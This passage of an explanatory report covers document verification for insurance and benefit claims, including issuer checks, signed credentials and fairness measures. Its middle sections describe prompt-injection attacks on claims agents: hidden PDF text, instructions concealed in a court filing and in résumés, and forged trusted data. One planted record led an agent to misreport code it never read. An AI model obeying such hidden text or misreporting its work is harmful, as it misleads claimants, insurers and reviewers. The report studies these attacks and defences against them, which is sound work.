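Zeng and colleagues blurred their test images, compressed them and added noise. Heavy noise lowered DocShield's F1 score for detection from 93.2% to 84.7%, and Gemini's from 83.2% to 61.2%. Blur lowered both scores less. F1 combines missed forgeries and false alarms in one score, so these drops could mean more forgeries accepted, more honest people flagged, or both. The researchers list false alarms on low-resolution or cluttered pages among DocShield's failures, but they give no rate. The MAIF experiment is closer to what an insurer needs because it measured false alarms on real customers' documents, though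 it counted them only by pixel.

At least one direct comparison between issuing countries is available, for identity cards. Das and colleagues report that a small model trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards had an equal error rate of 0.93% for Chile and 5.99% for Mexico. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the model rejects genuine cards as often as it accepts fakes. At those thresholds, the model would reject about 6 in 100 genuine Mexican cards and fewer than 1 in 100 genuine Chilean ones. The thresholds may differ between the two countries, so a bank that used a single threshold could see a larger or smaller gap.

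Das and colleagues warn that such differences can stay hidden until a system is in use, especially for scripts and issuing regions that are rare in the training data. Their test used four cameras to photograph the forged cards, but the published results combine all four. Fu and colleagues collected documents in Chinese, English and other languages but did not report a false positive rate for each language.

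## Checking with the issuer, and applicants whose papers cannot be checked

A forger controls everything on the page but not what the issuer has on file. Even if the altered £4,200 invoice shows no trace of editing, the garage's ledger still shows £1,200. To change that entry too, the forger would have to break into the garage's records or find an accomplice there.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a confirmation counts against forgery. Suppose garages confirm 95% of the genuine invoices an agent asks about and 1% of the forged ones (both figures are invented). A confirmation then divides the odds of forgery by 95, so a 2% chance falls to about 0.02%. A clean result from the pixel detector DDA divides the odds by only about 2.3.

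The garage might also say that it has no such invoice, or it might never reply. If the garage has no record of the invoice, that is strong evidence of forgery, although a clerk may have searched under the wrong name. A failure to reply mostly reflects how the garage runs its office. If the agent's software stores both results as "not confirmed", a customer of a badly run garage looks the same as a forger.

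Even a firm confirmation from the issuer establishes only where the document came from. The garage that inflated its own bill could confirm having issued it, and a passport office will confirm a stolen passport. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the identity-checking standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore separates three questions: whether the evidence is genuine, whether its details are accurate, and whether the applicant is its rightful owner. The last needs its own check, such as comparing the applicant's face with the photo.

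### Calls, queries and data links

The simplest check is a phone call. If the document is a garage invoice, for example, the agent should take the garage's number from an independent directory, because a forger can print an accomplice's number on the invoice. It should also ask the garage for the total, since a busy clerk may just agree to a figure the agent reads out. Calls can harm applicants. An employer who gets a call about a payslip may learn that a member of staff has claimed a benefit, so the agent should ask the applicant first.

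A database query is faster. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish authoritative sources from credible ones. An authoritative source is the issuer or a service with direct access to the issuer's records, while a credible source holds information traceable to an issuer or compiled from several places. A motor vehicle department is authoritative for driving licences. A credit agency could be a credible source for an address, but its copy may be months old. Queries often fail at the matching step when a person has married, moved, or has a name with two spellings. Governments have wrongly claimed debts from people because of mismatched data.

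With a payroll or bank link, the applicant logs in to the payroll company or bank and lets the insurer or benefit office fetch the record directly. The bank usually doesn't sign the data. The secure connection protects it only in transit, so a PDF made from it later is as easy to alter as any other. A link like this would have exposed the forged statements in the loan study, because the banks held those accounts under another person's name.

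Temoshok and colleagues also accept a lighter test, in which the checker sends a tiny payment and the applicant reports the amount. This shows that the applicant controls the account, but not what they earn. Even a full data link can give a false picture of income. It omits cash wages and any second account the applicant doesn't mention, and a sham company can make real payroll payments for a job that doesn't exist.

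### Signed credentials

A digital signature lets an issuer confirm a document without answering a query each time someone checks it. The issuer computes a short fingerprint of the data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the data makes the check fail.

With a mobile driving licence, the licensing authority digitally signs the holder's details and the phone holds its own secret key, so a copy of the data on another phone won't pass the check. Temoshok and colleagues reserve their highest grade of identity evidence, "superior", for documents that carry the issuer's digital signature and whose issuer enrolled the person in an attended session.

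Checking a signature avoids much of the guesswork in judging a photo of a card. For automated checks of such photos, the same guidelines allow a system to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. If 2% of documents are forged, the base rate used earlier, a system at both limits would reject 180 forgeries and 980 genuine documents out of 10,000, so 84% of the rejected documents would be genuine.

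The European Union plans to offer all residents an optional digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds signed credentials. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), the wallet's contents will include an identity card, driving licence, disability certificate and education records, and state registers will confirm the holder's entitlements. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet. Only three had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026), and a senior Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline.

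A signed credential can still be wrong if the register behind it has an error. Someone who has both the phone and its passcode, such as a controlling partner, may be able to present the credential as the owner. A thief who steals the issuer's signing key can produce perfect forgeries until the issuer withdraws the key and every checker stops accepting it. Wallets also don't help an agent check a garage invoice or a handwritten rent agreement.

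### Signed photos

Some cameras and image tools apply the same idea to pictures by attaching C2PA records to the files. Each record holds a fingerprint of the file and statements about the device, the time and any edits. Hardware or software on an approved list signs the record, rather than the photographer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows which key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. A claimant could take a properly signed photo of a neighbour's flooded kitchen and say the kitchen is their own.

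*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that the system also fell short of its narrower promises. Its clearest example is the Nikon Z6 III, a camera that the photographer Adam Horshack used to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA rules make revocation checks optional to protect users' privacy. Nikon had also suspended the service, but *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (PetaPixel, 2025) reported that photographers who already had a certificate could keep signing new images as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud.

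Other faults affect claims directly. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace the trusted timestamp, which could help someone claim for damage that happened before the policy began. Some signatures stop validating when certificates expire. One image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. An insurance dispute can easily last that long. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. A January 2026 version of the rules adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of the rest.

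Signed records can also make a genuine photo look fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, describes an attacker who makes a trivial AI edit to an authentic photo. The file then carries an accurate record of AI editing, and a crude checking tool labels the whole picture as AI-generated. The claimant who sharpened her lens receipt could cause the same result by accident. The study recommends showing where in the picture the edit was made and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. An agent could then see whether the tool had touched the price.

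### Electronic prescriptions

Electronic prescribing is an example of a signed channel replacing paper. Using a forged paper prescription takes a printer and someone willing to hand it over the counter. For electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs such as opioids, US federal rules require the prescriber to complete a two-factor login, which combines two separate proofs of identity. Under eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, this login counts as the prescriber's legal signature. It also normally makes the prescribing software add its own digital signature and archive the record.

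Prescribers may sign a prescription with a personal key, but eCFR's *Digitally signing the prescription with the individual practitioner's private key* allows the software to send it to the pharmacy without that signature. In that case, under eCFR's *Archiving the initial record*, either the last company to pass the prescription along signs it, or the pharmacy's own system signs it on receipt. This signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but the pharmacy has to rely on the prescriber's login as evidence that a doctor wrote the prescription.

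Criminals have therefore targeted logins. In November 2026 a Florida man, Devin Magarian, pleaded guilty over a scheme in which a group took over physicians' prescribing accounts from December 2022 to March 2024. The group used automated software to issue thousands of prescriptions to fictitious patients, according to *Florida man pleads guilty in prescription oxycodone scheme that victimized Nassau doctors* (Mullarkey, 2026). Many of the doctors noticed a surge of text messages in the days before they lost control of their phones and then their accounts, which suggests that the attackers wanted the phones to get past the second login step. More widely, the US Drug Enforcement Administration reported in its *Diversion News* (2024) that pharmacies had filled tens of thousands of fake electronic prescriptions in the names of clinicians who knew nothing about them.

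Other criminals steal a clinician's identity and open a new account with it. GovCIO Media's *DEA Highlights Industry Role to Combat Rising Prescription Fraud* describes an account opened in a kidney specialist's name that sent almost 850 prescriptions in 72 hours. An agent at a pharmacy that received one of these prescriptions might have found nothing wrong with it, but the companies that carry prescriptions between clinics and pharmacies could have seen the volume. DEA investigator Erin Hager asks those companies to look for such patterns and to pause for a quick check rather than refuse outright.

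The signed channel has made casual forgery harder, but one stolen login now yields far more than one stolen prescription pad did. Paper forgery also continues. In August 2026, the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Fraudulent Prescription Alert* (2026) warned of an organised group presenting computer-printed prescriptions for oxycodone. The warning signs included a patient who was new to the pharmacy, payment in cash with a discount card, and a woman collecting the drug for someone else. A genuine patient who is uninsured, has just moved and is too ill to leave the house could match all three.

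### When a missing signature is evidence

Once some documents carry a signature or a confirmation, it is tempting to suspect the rest. The argument runs as follows.

1. Documents that an issuer has signed or confirmed are forged less often than documents in general.
2. Unverified documents are therefore forged more often than documents in general.
3. An applicant who sends an unverified document therefore deserves suspicion.

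The first premise is true of any reasonable system, even after the Nikon affair. The second follows by arithmetic, because removing the safer documents from a pile leaves a higher share of forgeries in the remainder. The argument fails at the third step, because "more often" could mean ten times as often or hardly any difference. The size of the difference depends on how many honest applicants also lack a signature:

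likelihood ratio of a missing signature = share of forged documents without one / share of genuine documents without one

Suppose two groups each send 10,000 documents, of which 2% are forged, and no forged document has a valid signature. In group A, 95% of honest applicants have an issuer that signs its documents, compared with 30% in group B.

| | Genuine, signed | Genuine, unsigned | Forged, unsigned | Share of unsigned documents that are forged |
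|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 9,310 | 490 | 200 | 29.0% |
| Group B | 2,940 | 6,860 | 200 | 2.8% |

In group A the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20, so a missing signature is a good reason to look closer. In group B it is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, which barely raises the chance of forgery above the original 2%. An agent trained on both groups together would learn that 5.2% of unsigned documents are forged, which is wrong for both groups. If it referred every unsigned document to an investigator, it would catch all 400 forgeries but also refer 5% of the honest people in group A and 70% of those in group B, although the groups are equally honest.

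The serious objection is that if an insurer is lenient with people whose issuers don't sign, forgers will claim to have such an issuer. Suppose all 200 forgers in group A did this. Group B would then contain 400 forgeries among 7,260 unsigned documents, or 5.5%. That is twice the earlier share, so unsigned documents need another kind of check before they are accepted. But more than nine in ten would still be genuine, so refusing them would mostly harm honest people.

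An agent can check whether the particular issuer digitally signs this kind of document. It shouldn't guess which group the applicant belongs to, because the guess would probably rest on nationality or income. If a bank has signed every statement since January, an unsigned one from March needs an explanation, though the applicant may have sent a screenshot, which doesn't preserve the signature. A missing signature is no evidence of forgery when the issuer is a garage that has never signed anything.

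The organisations behind signed media accept much of this. C2PA warns in its assessment of possible harms that content without credentials may still deserve trust, because some creators have legitimate reasons not to use them. World Privacy Forum cautions in *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* that missing metadata can count against content anyway. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media become common. Under the formula above, some of that scepticism would be justified, but only towards people who could easily have obtained a signature.

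### Who lacks checkable records

Temoshok and colleagues list people who may be unable to prove their identity in the usual way. Their list includes people who can't obtain the required documents, homeless people, people with disabilities, older people, victims of identity theft or natural disasters, and anyone without a bank account, a credit history or good internet access.

Applicants whose papers cannot be checked face different difficulties. A migrant may have a genuine diploma or birth certificate from an office that doesn't answer foreign enquiries. An informal worker earns real wages that no payroll system records. A homeless applicant has no address to which a benefit office could post a code. A family claiming for flood damage may have lost their proof of what they owned in the same flood. Some C2PA signing software may also require a recent phone or operating system, so applicants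 with older devices may be unable to use it.

These groups are large. The International Labour Organization estimates that about two billion people, more than half of the world's workers, are in informal jobs. The World Bank has estimated that around 800 million people have no official identity document. In the United States, a federal survey found that 4.2% of households had no bank account in 2023, and the official one-night count in January 2024 found about 771,000 homeless people. But these figures count people by their circumstances, and many of those people do have some papers an agent could check. An insurer or benefit office needs to know what share of its own honest applicants have documents that no issuer will confirm, and it would have to measure that itself.

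### What extra proof costs eligible people

When an agent can't verify a document, the obvious response is to ask for another one. Some eligible people never supply one, so asking can do harm even though it isn't a refusal.

In 2018, Arkansas required some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to report their work or an exemption each month. About 18,000 people lost coverage. Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states, and estimated that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had not heard of the rule or found the reporting confusing. Since so few people failed to qualify, much of the coverage loss probably came from having to prove that they met the requirement or were exempt.

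The effect of requiring documents is clearer in Kansas, where a law required people registering to vote to submit a document proving citizenship. It blocked about 31,000 applicants, around 12% of the total. In *Fish v. Schwab* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the law. The trial court had found that at most 39 non-citizens had registered or tried to register in the previous 19 years.

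Neither case involved forged documents, and a claimant owed £7,000 may try harder than someone filling in a voter form, so the cases can't supply a drop-out rate for insurance claims. But they do show that an organisation can't assume everyone who fails to send a further document had something to hide. An agent that closes these people's applications as "withdrawn" would make its record look better, because they wouldn't be counted as wrongful refusals.

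### Other ways to prove identity

NIST's main alternative is the trusted referee, a trained person who can make a risk-based decision when the standard process fails. If official records only partly match an applicant's details, the referee must review evidence that could explain the difference, such as proof of a recent move or a change of name. If no record exists, the referee may compare the applicant's other papers with the strongest one available. The applicant might also bring an "applicant reference", someone who vouches for their identity or for circumstances such as homelessness. The organisation must check the reference's identity at least as strictly as the applicant's.

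The guidelines also allow expired documents, which can still help show who someone is. Each service sets its own policy on them, and the organisation relying on the result decides whether to accept it.

Temoshok and colleagues require services to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched official records, because thieves use such hints to correct stolen data. An honest person with an outdated address on file may therefore learn only that the check failed. This makes referees more important, because they can examine the mismatch without revealing it to a thief. The guidelines recommend offering a referee to people who fail an automated fraud check, and a service that does so must give the referee a summary of what went wrong.

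Much of this is advice. Services must document how they handle exceptions and give applicants an easy-to-find way to complain, but they only "should" provide referees. NIST's *Use of Trusted Referees*, which describes the previous edition, called referees optional.

US rules also let a bank verify a new customer without documents, for example by comparing details with a credit agency or checking references with another bank, and the bank's procedures must cover people who can't show a current government photo ID. These checks help someone who has lost a passport more than they help a recent migrant, who may have no credit file and no previous bank. EU law gives legal residents, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a basic bank account, but the bank must still carry out its money-laundering checks.

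All of these routes concern identity. NIST expressly leaves out using a reference's statement to establish eligibility for benefits, and a reference can't confirm what a car repair cost. An organisation would have to build its own equivalents for claims. An insurer could inspect the repaired car or accept a bank record of the payment to the garage, and a benefit office could accept records of rent transfers in place of a letter from a landlord who won't reply.

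There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. It would help to know how many honest applicants are approved only because of a referee, how long they wait, and how many impostors get through. Services that follow NIST's guidelines should already have some of the data, because they must record why they used a referee in each case, what evidence the applicant presented and what the referee decided. To count the impostors, they would also need to follow up on the people referees approved.

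## Documents that give the agent instructions

In prompt injection, someone puts text into material that an agent will read, intending the agent to treat it as an instruction. For example, a claimant's letter might end with the line "approve this claim". A trusted referee would find the line odd and read on, but a language model may follow it because it receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stream of text.

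A forged invoice gives the agent false information, and it would mislead a human clerk in the same way. An injected instruction is meant to control the reader, and it can appear in a document with no false facts. Suppose a claimant writes a true account of a real accident, with nothing forged, and hides a line in the file telling any AI system to pay at once. If she hides the same line in the garage's invoice for £1,200, the altered invoice counts as forged, but every figure on it is still correct. The garage would confirm the amount, and a visual forgery detector would find no altered figures.

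### What the page shows and what the software extracts

A person who opens a PDF sees the page, but an agent often gets text that separate software has extracted from the file, and the two can differ. A PDF stores each character as a code. The font holds the shape to draw for that code, and a separate table gives the letter it stands for, so that people can search and copy the text. The PDF standard doesn't require the shape and the letter to match.

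Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call a file with two conflicting versions a "split-view PDF". They found 25 ways to make one, which fall into four groups:

- The software replaces visible words with different ones.
- The software extracts text that nobody can see, for example because it is white on white.
- The software extracts visible text in a different order from the one a person reads.
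- The font information is incomplete, so the software has to guess the characters.

A filter for invisible text helps only with white-on-white writing and similar tricks. It doesn't address text in the wrong order, which can cause serious errors in a claim. For example, if a statement has separate columns for the amounts claimed and approved, software that mixes up the columns can attach a figure to the wrong label.

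Liu and Ming tested whether such differences reach the model by using 25 methods to make PDFs whose extracted version contained a harmless false statement or a wrong answer. They then gave seven commercial AI services ordinary tasks, such as summarising the file. Between 12 and 21 of the methods worked at least once on each service. When Liu and Ming removed the trick but changed nothing else, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

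The conversion software seems to matter more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different strength failed on the same 15 methods. Google's Gemini 3 web chat resisted all 25 methods in files of up to 80 pages but failed on 21 in a 120-page file, a length that a bundle of medical records can easily reach. It probably failed because it switched from looking at the pages to extracting their text, and users got no notice of the change.

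### Hidden text in real submissions

In July 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. The motion contained instructions in white three-point type, telling any AI model that reviewed the filing to agree with it. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that someone working for the court noticed unusual white space on the page. Koebler's news site downloaded the filings from the court's website and also found the hidden text. The court didn't use AI to process filings, so the instructions didn't affect any ruling.

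Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions that lawyers in a Brazilian labour court tried the same thing earlier in the year and were fined. We can't tell how common the practice is from cases that come to light because somebody spots a gap on a page.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instruction. Instead, applicants hid lists of skills or invented experience in them, presumably so that the software would find matching keywords. The 1% figure comes from automated detectors that the researchers checked by hand on only a small sample, so it may include some résumés without injections.

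The figure may not apply to claims. A job-seeker can send the same résumé to a hundred employers, while a driver usually has one accident to claim for. No comparable count seems to exist for insurance, benefits, prescriptions or bank identity checks.

### Whether the instructions work

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested injected instructions in industrial paperwork such as supplier quotes and safety data sheets. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. This overstates the danger from applicants, because half the attempts added the instructions directly to the user's prompt, which an applicant can't normally reach. When the instructions were inside the document, 57.0% of attempts succeeded. Three of the five models were also small open ones, against which more than 80% of attempts succeeded.

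The most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, failed in 10.7% of attempts. Its failure rates were 0% to 5% when text told it to ignore its task, leave out information, change the output format or leak data, but 45% when text supplied a false fact. OpenAI's older GPT-4o failed every time the text supplied a false fact. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction to a fact looks like normal use, so the model is less likely to resist it.

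In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in academic papers and asked GPT-5-mini to review the papers. General orders to be positive had little effect, but instructions aimed at particular parts of the review changed its ratings. A claims agent might likewise ignore "approve everything" but accept a hidden note that the treatment followed an accident.

Noticing an injection doesn't always stop an agent from disclosing confidential information. In one of Watson and colleagues' trials, Claude Sonnet ignored an attempt to change a price to one cent, used the correct total of $11,040 and reported the problem. In another, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number but repeated the number in the warning.

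### Planted data that looks trustworthy

Some attacks use data in place of an instruction and disguise where the data came from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide what a model reads into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The attacker can add text A only to the untrusted part. The two kinds of attack then differ in how the model treats A:

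instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

The sign ≈ means the model gives almost the same output in both cases. With instruction injection, the model behaves as if the insurer had written the attacker's text. With agent data injection, the model still does the insurer's task but treats the attacker's text as a fact from a trusted source.

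Suppose an agent's case file has a field for the hospital's reply and a box for the claimant's comments. A fraudster could format a comment to look like a second reply from the hospital, confirming the bill. Ordinary software would still treat everything in the box as a comment, but a language model infers structure from how the text looks, so it may treat the comment as the hospital's answer. The fraudster would then have faked a confirmation from the issuer, the strongest evidence available, without access to the hospital's records.

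Hidden skills in a résumé are different, since the screening model reads them as the applicant's own claims, though it may wrongly believe them.

Choi and colleagues tested instruction injection and agent data injection on an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, and agent data injection in 49.1% of 108. A filter trained to catch injected instructions detected none of the 108 data injections. The researchers used models from late 2025. Newer models may resist data injection better, but good results against injected instructions are not evidence that they do.

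Human approval didn't solve the problem either. The researchers also attacked three programming agents that ask the user before running a command. In one attack, a planted record made it appear that the agent had already examined a piece of code, so it recommended accepting code it had never read. It based its explanation to the user on the same false record. In the simulated tasks, a second AI model that checked the actions referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but gave the right reason only once. An insurer's reviewer who reads only the agent's summary could make the same mistake, so the reviewer needs to see the hospital's original reply.

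### Screening files before the agent reads them

Many filters look for suspicious phrases in text already extracted from a document, when the evidence that the text was invisible may be gone. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested whether this matters in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents and hid instructions in 9,774 of them. The harmless files included matched versions of the injected ones, made from the same base documents, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a type of document.

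Meta's PromptGuard filter, which was given only the extracted text, detected 25.2% of the injected files. The researchers' hybrid detector, which also examined the structure of the PDF, detected 971 of the 973 in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, for an F1 score of 0.960.

The detector was right 95.9% of the time on just the injected files and their 973 matched harmless versions, which means it made about 80 errors there. Nearly all of its false alarms must therefore have been on the matched files, where its false positive rate was about 8%. It flagged almost none of the other 973 harmless files.

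Suppose 1% of 10,000 submitted files contain an injection, as in the résumé study, and the detector finds all 100. If all 9,900 honest files resembled the matched ones, the detector would also flag about 790 of them, and 89% of flagged files would be harmless. If only a tenth of the honest files resembled the matched ones, it would flag about 79 honest files, and 44% of flagged files would be harmless.

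Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results don't show broad robustness in the real world. All their documents were synthetic and one page long, and one program made all the injected files. The test had no scans and no attackers who adapted to the detector. A harder test used attack types that the detector hadn't seen in training, including one that spelled out its message as an acrostic. For that type, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless match in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

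A simpler model that read only the text got a perfect score on the main test because it had learned to recognise markers that the researchers' program left in the injected files. Real attackers wouldn't leave those markers, so a buyer should be wary if a vendor reports a perfect score on its own test files.

### Comparing the page with the text

Another check converts each page to an image and compares what a person would see with what the software extracted. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors does this with a model that reads both images and text. It doesn't depend on how someone hid the text. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues that detection should work this way, because there are too many hiding methods to list.

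The method is slow but practical. In Liu and Ming's test on academic papers, turning the pages into images and reading them took more than 20 seconds per file, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for a scanner that inspects the file's structure. At 20 seconds each, the 100,000 claim documents that the insurer MAIF handles a month would take about 556 hours of computing, which is less than a month on one machine. Most would also be shorter than an academic paper, so they should take less time.

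Reading errors are a bigger worry. A misread digit on a creased, faint receipt would look like a conflict between the page and the hidden text, so people with bad scanners would again be wrongly flagged more often.

An agent could avoid the comparison by reading only the image. This would exclude hidden text, but not an instruction in small print. It would also discard useful evidence, such as the old name in the bookmarks of the forged pay stubs described earlier. It seems better to base the decision on the visible page and use the extracted text only to examine the file.

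### Separating reading from deciding

Developers can also split the agent into two parts. One is a model that reads the document and fills in fields such as the date, amount and diagnosis, but cannot make payments. The other decides the claim from those fields and never sees the document. A field that accepts only a date or a number cannot contain an instruction. The fixed insurance formulas described earlier could serve as the second part.

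*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested a defence of this kind, which keeps a résumé's text separate from the instructions to the AI screener. In a synthetic test, this separation alone stopped every attack from changing the outcome, while a full set of filters without it let 16.7% of attacks through.

False facts can still pass through the fields. Choi and colleagues tested a two-model design in which the deciding model never read untrusted text directly. Their data attacks still succeeded 25.0% of the time because the reading model extracted the wrong values.

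The separation also puts honest people with unusual paperwork at a disadvantage. A claimant whose employer has closed may explain in a letter why she is sending bank records instead of payslips. If the form has no field for this, it shows the deciding part only that the payslips are missing. The reading model should at least be able to record that the letter contains an explanation, so that a person can read the letter.

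### Limiting payments and labelling facts

Ordinary software outside the model can enforce limits that no text in a document can change. It can cap how much the agent pays on its own, or send money only to an account the insurer already has on file. A cap reduces the loss from one bad decision, but a fraudster can submit several claims below it, and honest people with large claims have to wait.

In a stricter defence, the software labels each fact with its source and keeps the label through every later step. In the medical claim described earlier, the insurer's records show that the policy is in force, but the accident appears only in the discharge summary the patient uploaded. The agent may consider the summary, but the software won't let it record the accident as confirmed by the hospital.

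Choi and colleagues measured what several defences cost in ordinary work:

| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on genuine field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of sources | 0% | 36.5% |

The random codes help the model recognise genuine fields because an attacker can't easily guess the codes. They failed mostly when an attack added a false item, such as a transaction in an account history, to a list that the agent processed as a whole. An agent that adds up someone's income from a bank record processes a list in the same way. A less strict form of source tracking let 23.1% of attacks through because a programming error dropped the labels when a model extracted values from the data.

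Strict tracking stopped every attack but left the agent unable to finish most of its work. A claims agent follows more fixed steps than the general office agent in the test, so it might be able to finish more of its work under strict tracking, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Labels could also hurt people whose papers no issuer will confirm, because nearly every important fact in their claims would be labeled "applicant". If the software refused to pay on such facts, it would turn away the same honest people that a rule against unsigned documents would. The label should stop the agent from mistaking a claimant's statement for an issuer's confirmation, but it is not a reason to disbelieve the statement.

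### Innocent hidden text

Genuine files can contain hidden text. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to the image of a page to make it searchable. If the software misreads £1,200 as £1,280, the hidden text won't match the page. Accessibility tools add replacement text for the screen readers that blind people use. A template may also still contain a previous user's words in white.

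Liu and Ming ran their structural scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, as examples of harmless files. It found signs of hidden text in 0.48% of the web files and 0.11% of the papers, and replacement text in 0.46% and 0.02%. It found fonts with incomplete information in only 0.24% of the web files but 6.81% of the papers, because academic typesetting software often leaves the information out. The researchers inspected 30 of these font findings by hand, and all were harmless.

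The choice of software therefore greatly affected whose files the scanner flagged. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to select files for a closer check, and advise against blocking files on its findings alone. Neither collection consisted of claim documents, so an insurer would have to measure the rates for its own customers.

Even a real instruction to an AI system can have an innocent explanation. Watson and colleagues mention teachers who hide odd instructions in assignments to catch students using chatbots. A student who sent such an assignment to a benefit office as proof of enrolment would be submitting a prompt injection without knowing it.

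The applicant may not have made the file. It could come from a garage, a landlord, a claims adviser or a relative who is better with computers. If a benefit office rejected every file with hidden instructions, a landlord in a dispute with a tenant could sabotage the tenant's application by adding hidden instructions to the rent agreement.

### What a detected injection proves

An injected instruction is text written to influence an AI system, such as a sentence telling it to approve a claim. If the text is invisible, someone probably meant to hide it from human readers, since scanning software wouldn't normally generate such a sentence. Finding the instruction doesn't show who added it or whether the applicant knew about it, and the claim itself may be entirely true.

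It also doesn't show that the agent obeyed. To find out, the insurer could run the case again without the hidden text and compare the decisions. It would need several runs of each version, because agents can give different answers to the same file.

The Connecticut court had much stronger evidence about the plaintiff. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The plaintiff admitted adding the instructions and described them as an audit of the court's AI systems. After the court warned against concealed text, the plaintiff hid more of it, including on the morning of the hearing, and called the later messages a joke. The judge didn't find the explanation credible and treated the concealment as evidence of a malicious purpose. That inference was reasonable because the plaintiff had written the filings, but it would be weak for a claimant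 who passed on an invoice written by a garage.

Even so, the court held a hearing before it imposed a penalty. It withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required paper filings, which allowed the case to continue. An insurer that finds hidden instructions in an invoice could show similar restraint by keeping the original file, asking the garage for a fresh copy, and deciding the claim on the visible contents.

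## How to measure whether suspicion falls unequally

An insurer can handle every suspicious file with restraint and still suspect some groups far more often than others. A single case can't show this, so someone has to sort applicants into groups, count the flags and the mistaken flags in each, and compare. There are several reasonable ways to compare, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

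The best-documented example comes from Amsterdam, which began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Smart Check was a statistical scoring model, not an agent built on a language model, and it didn't look for forged documents. But the city tried hard to treat groups equally and let outsiders examine the result. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, gives the figures by group.

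### Four ways to count

As in the earlier table of invented claims, flagged cases are either true positives (TP) or false positives (FP), and unflagged cases are either false negatives (FN) or true negatives (TN). Here a flag is correct if the case deserved a closer look, whether or not it involved forgery. N is the number of people in the group.

| Measure | Formula | The complaint it expresses |
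|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / N | "You pick out people like us more often." |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | "I did nothing wrong, and you were still more likely to pick me." |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | "When you flag one of us, you are more often mistaken." |
| Wrongly flagged share | FP / N | "Our group bears more of the needless investigations." |

The share of each group that is flagged is the only one of these measures that doesn't require knowing who deserved a flag. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, points out that a selective check counts as a disadvantage in law even if no penalty follows. An organisation might defend flagging one group more often by saying it finds more wrong there, but checking a group more also turns up more offences in it, which can give a distorted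 picture of its members.

The other three all count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. For Smart Check's first version, the results were:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

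Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so both critics and defenders of the model could cite correct figures.

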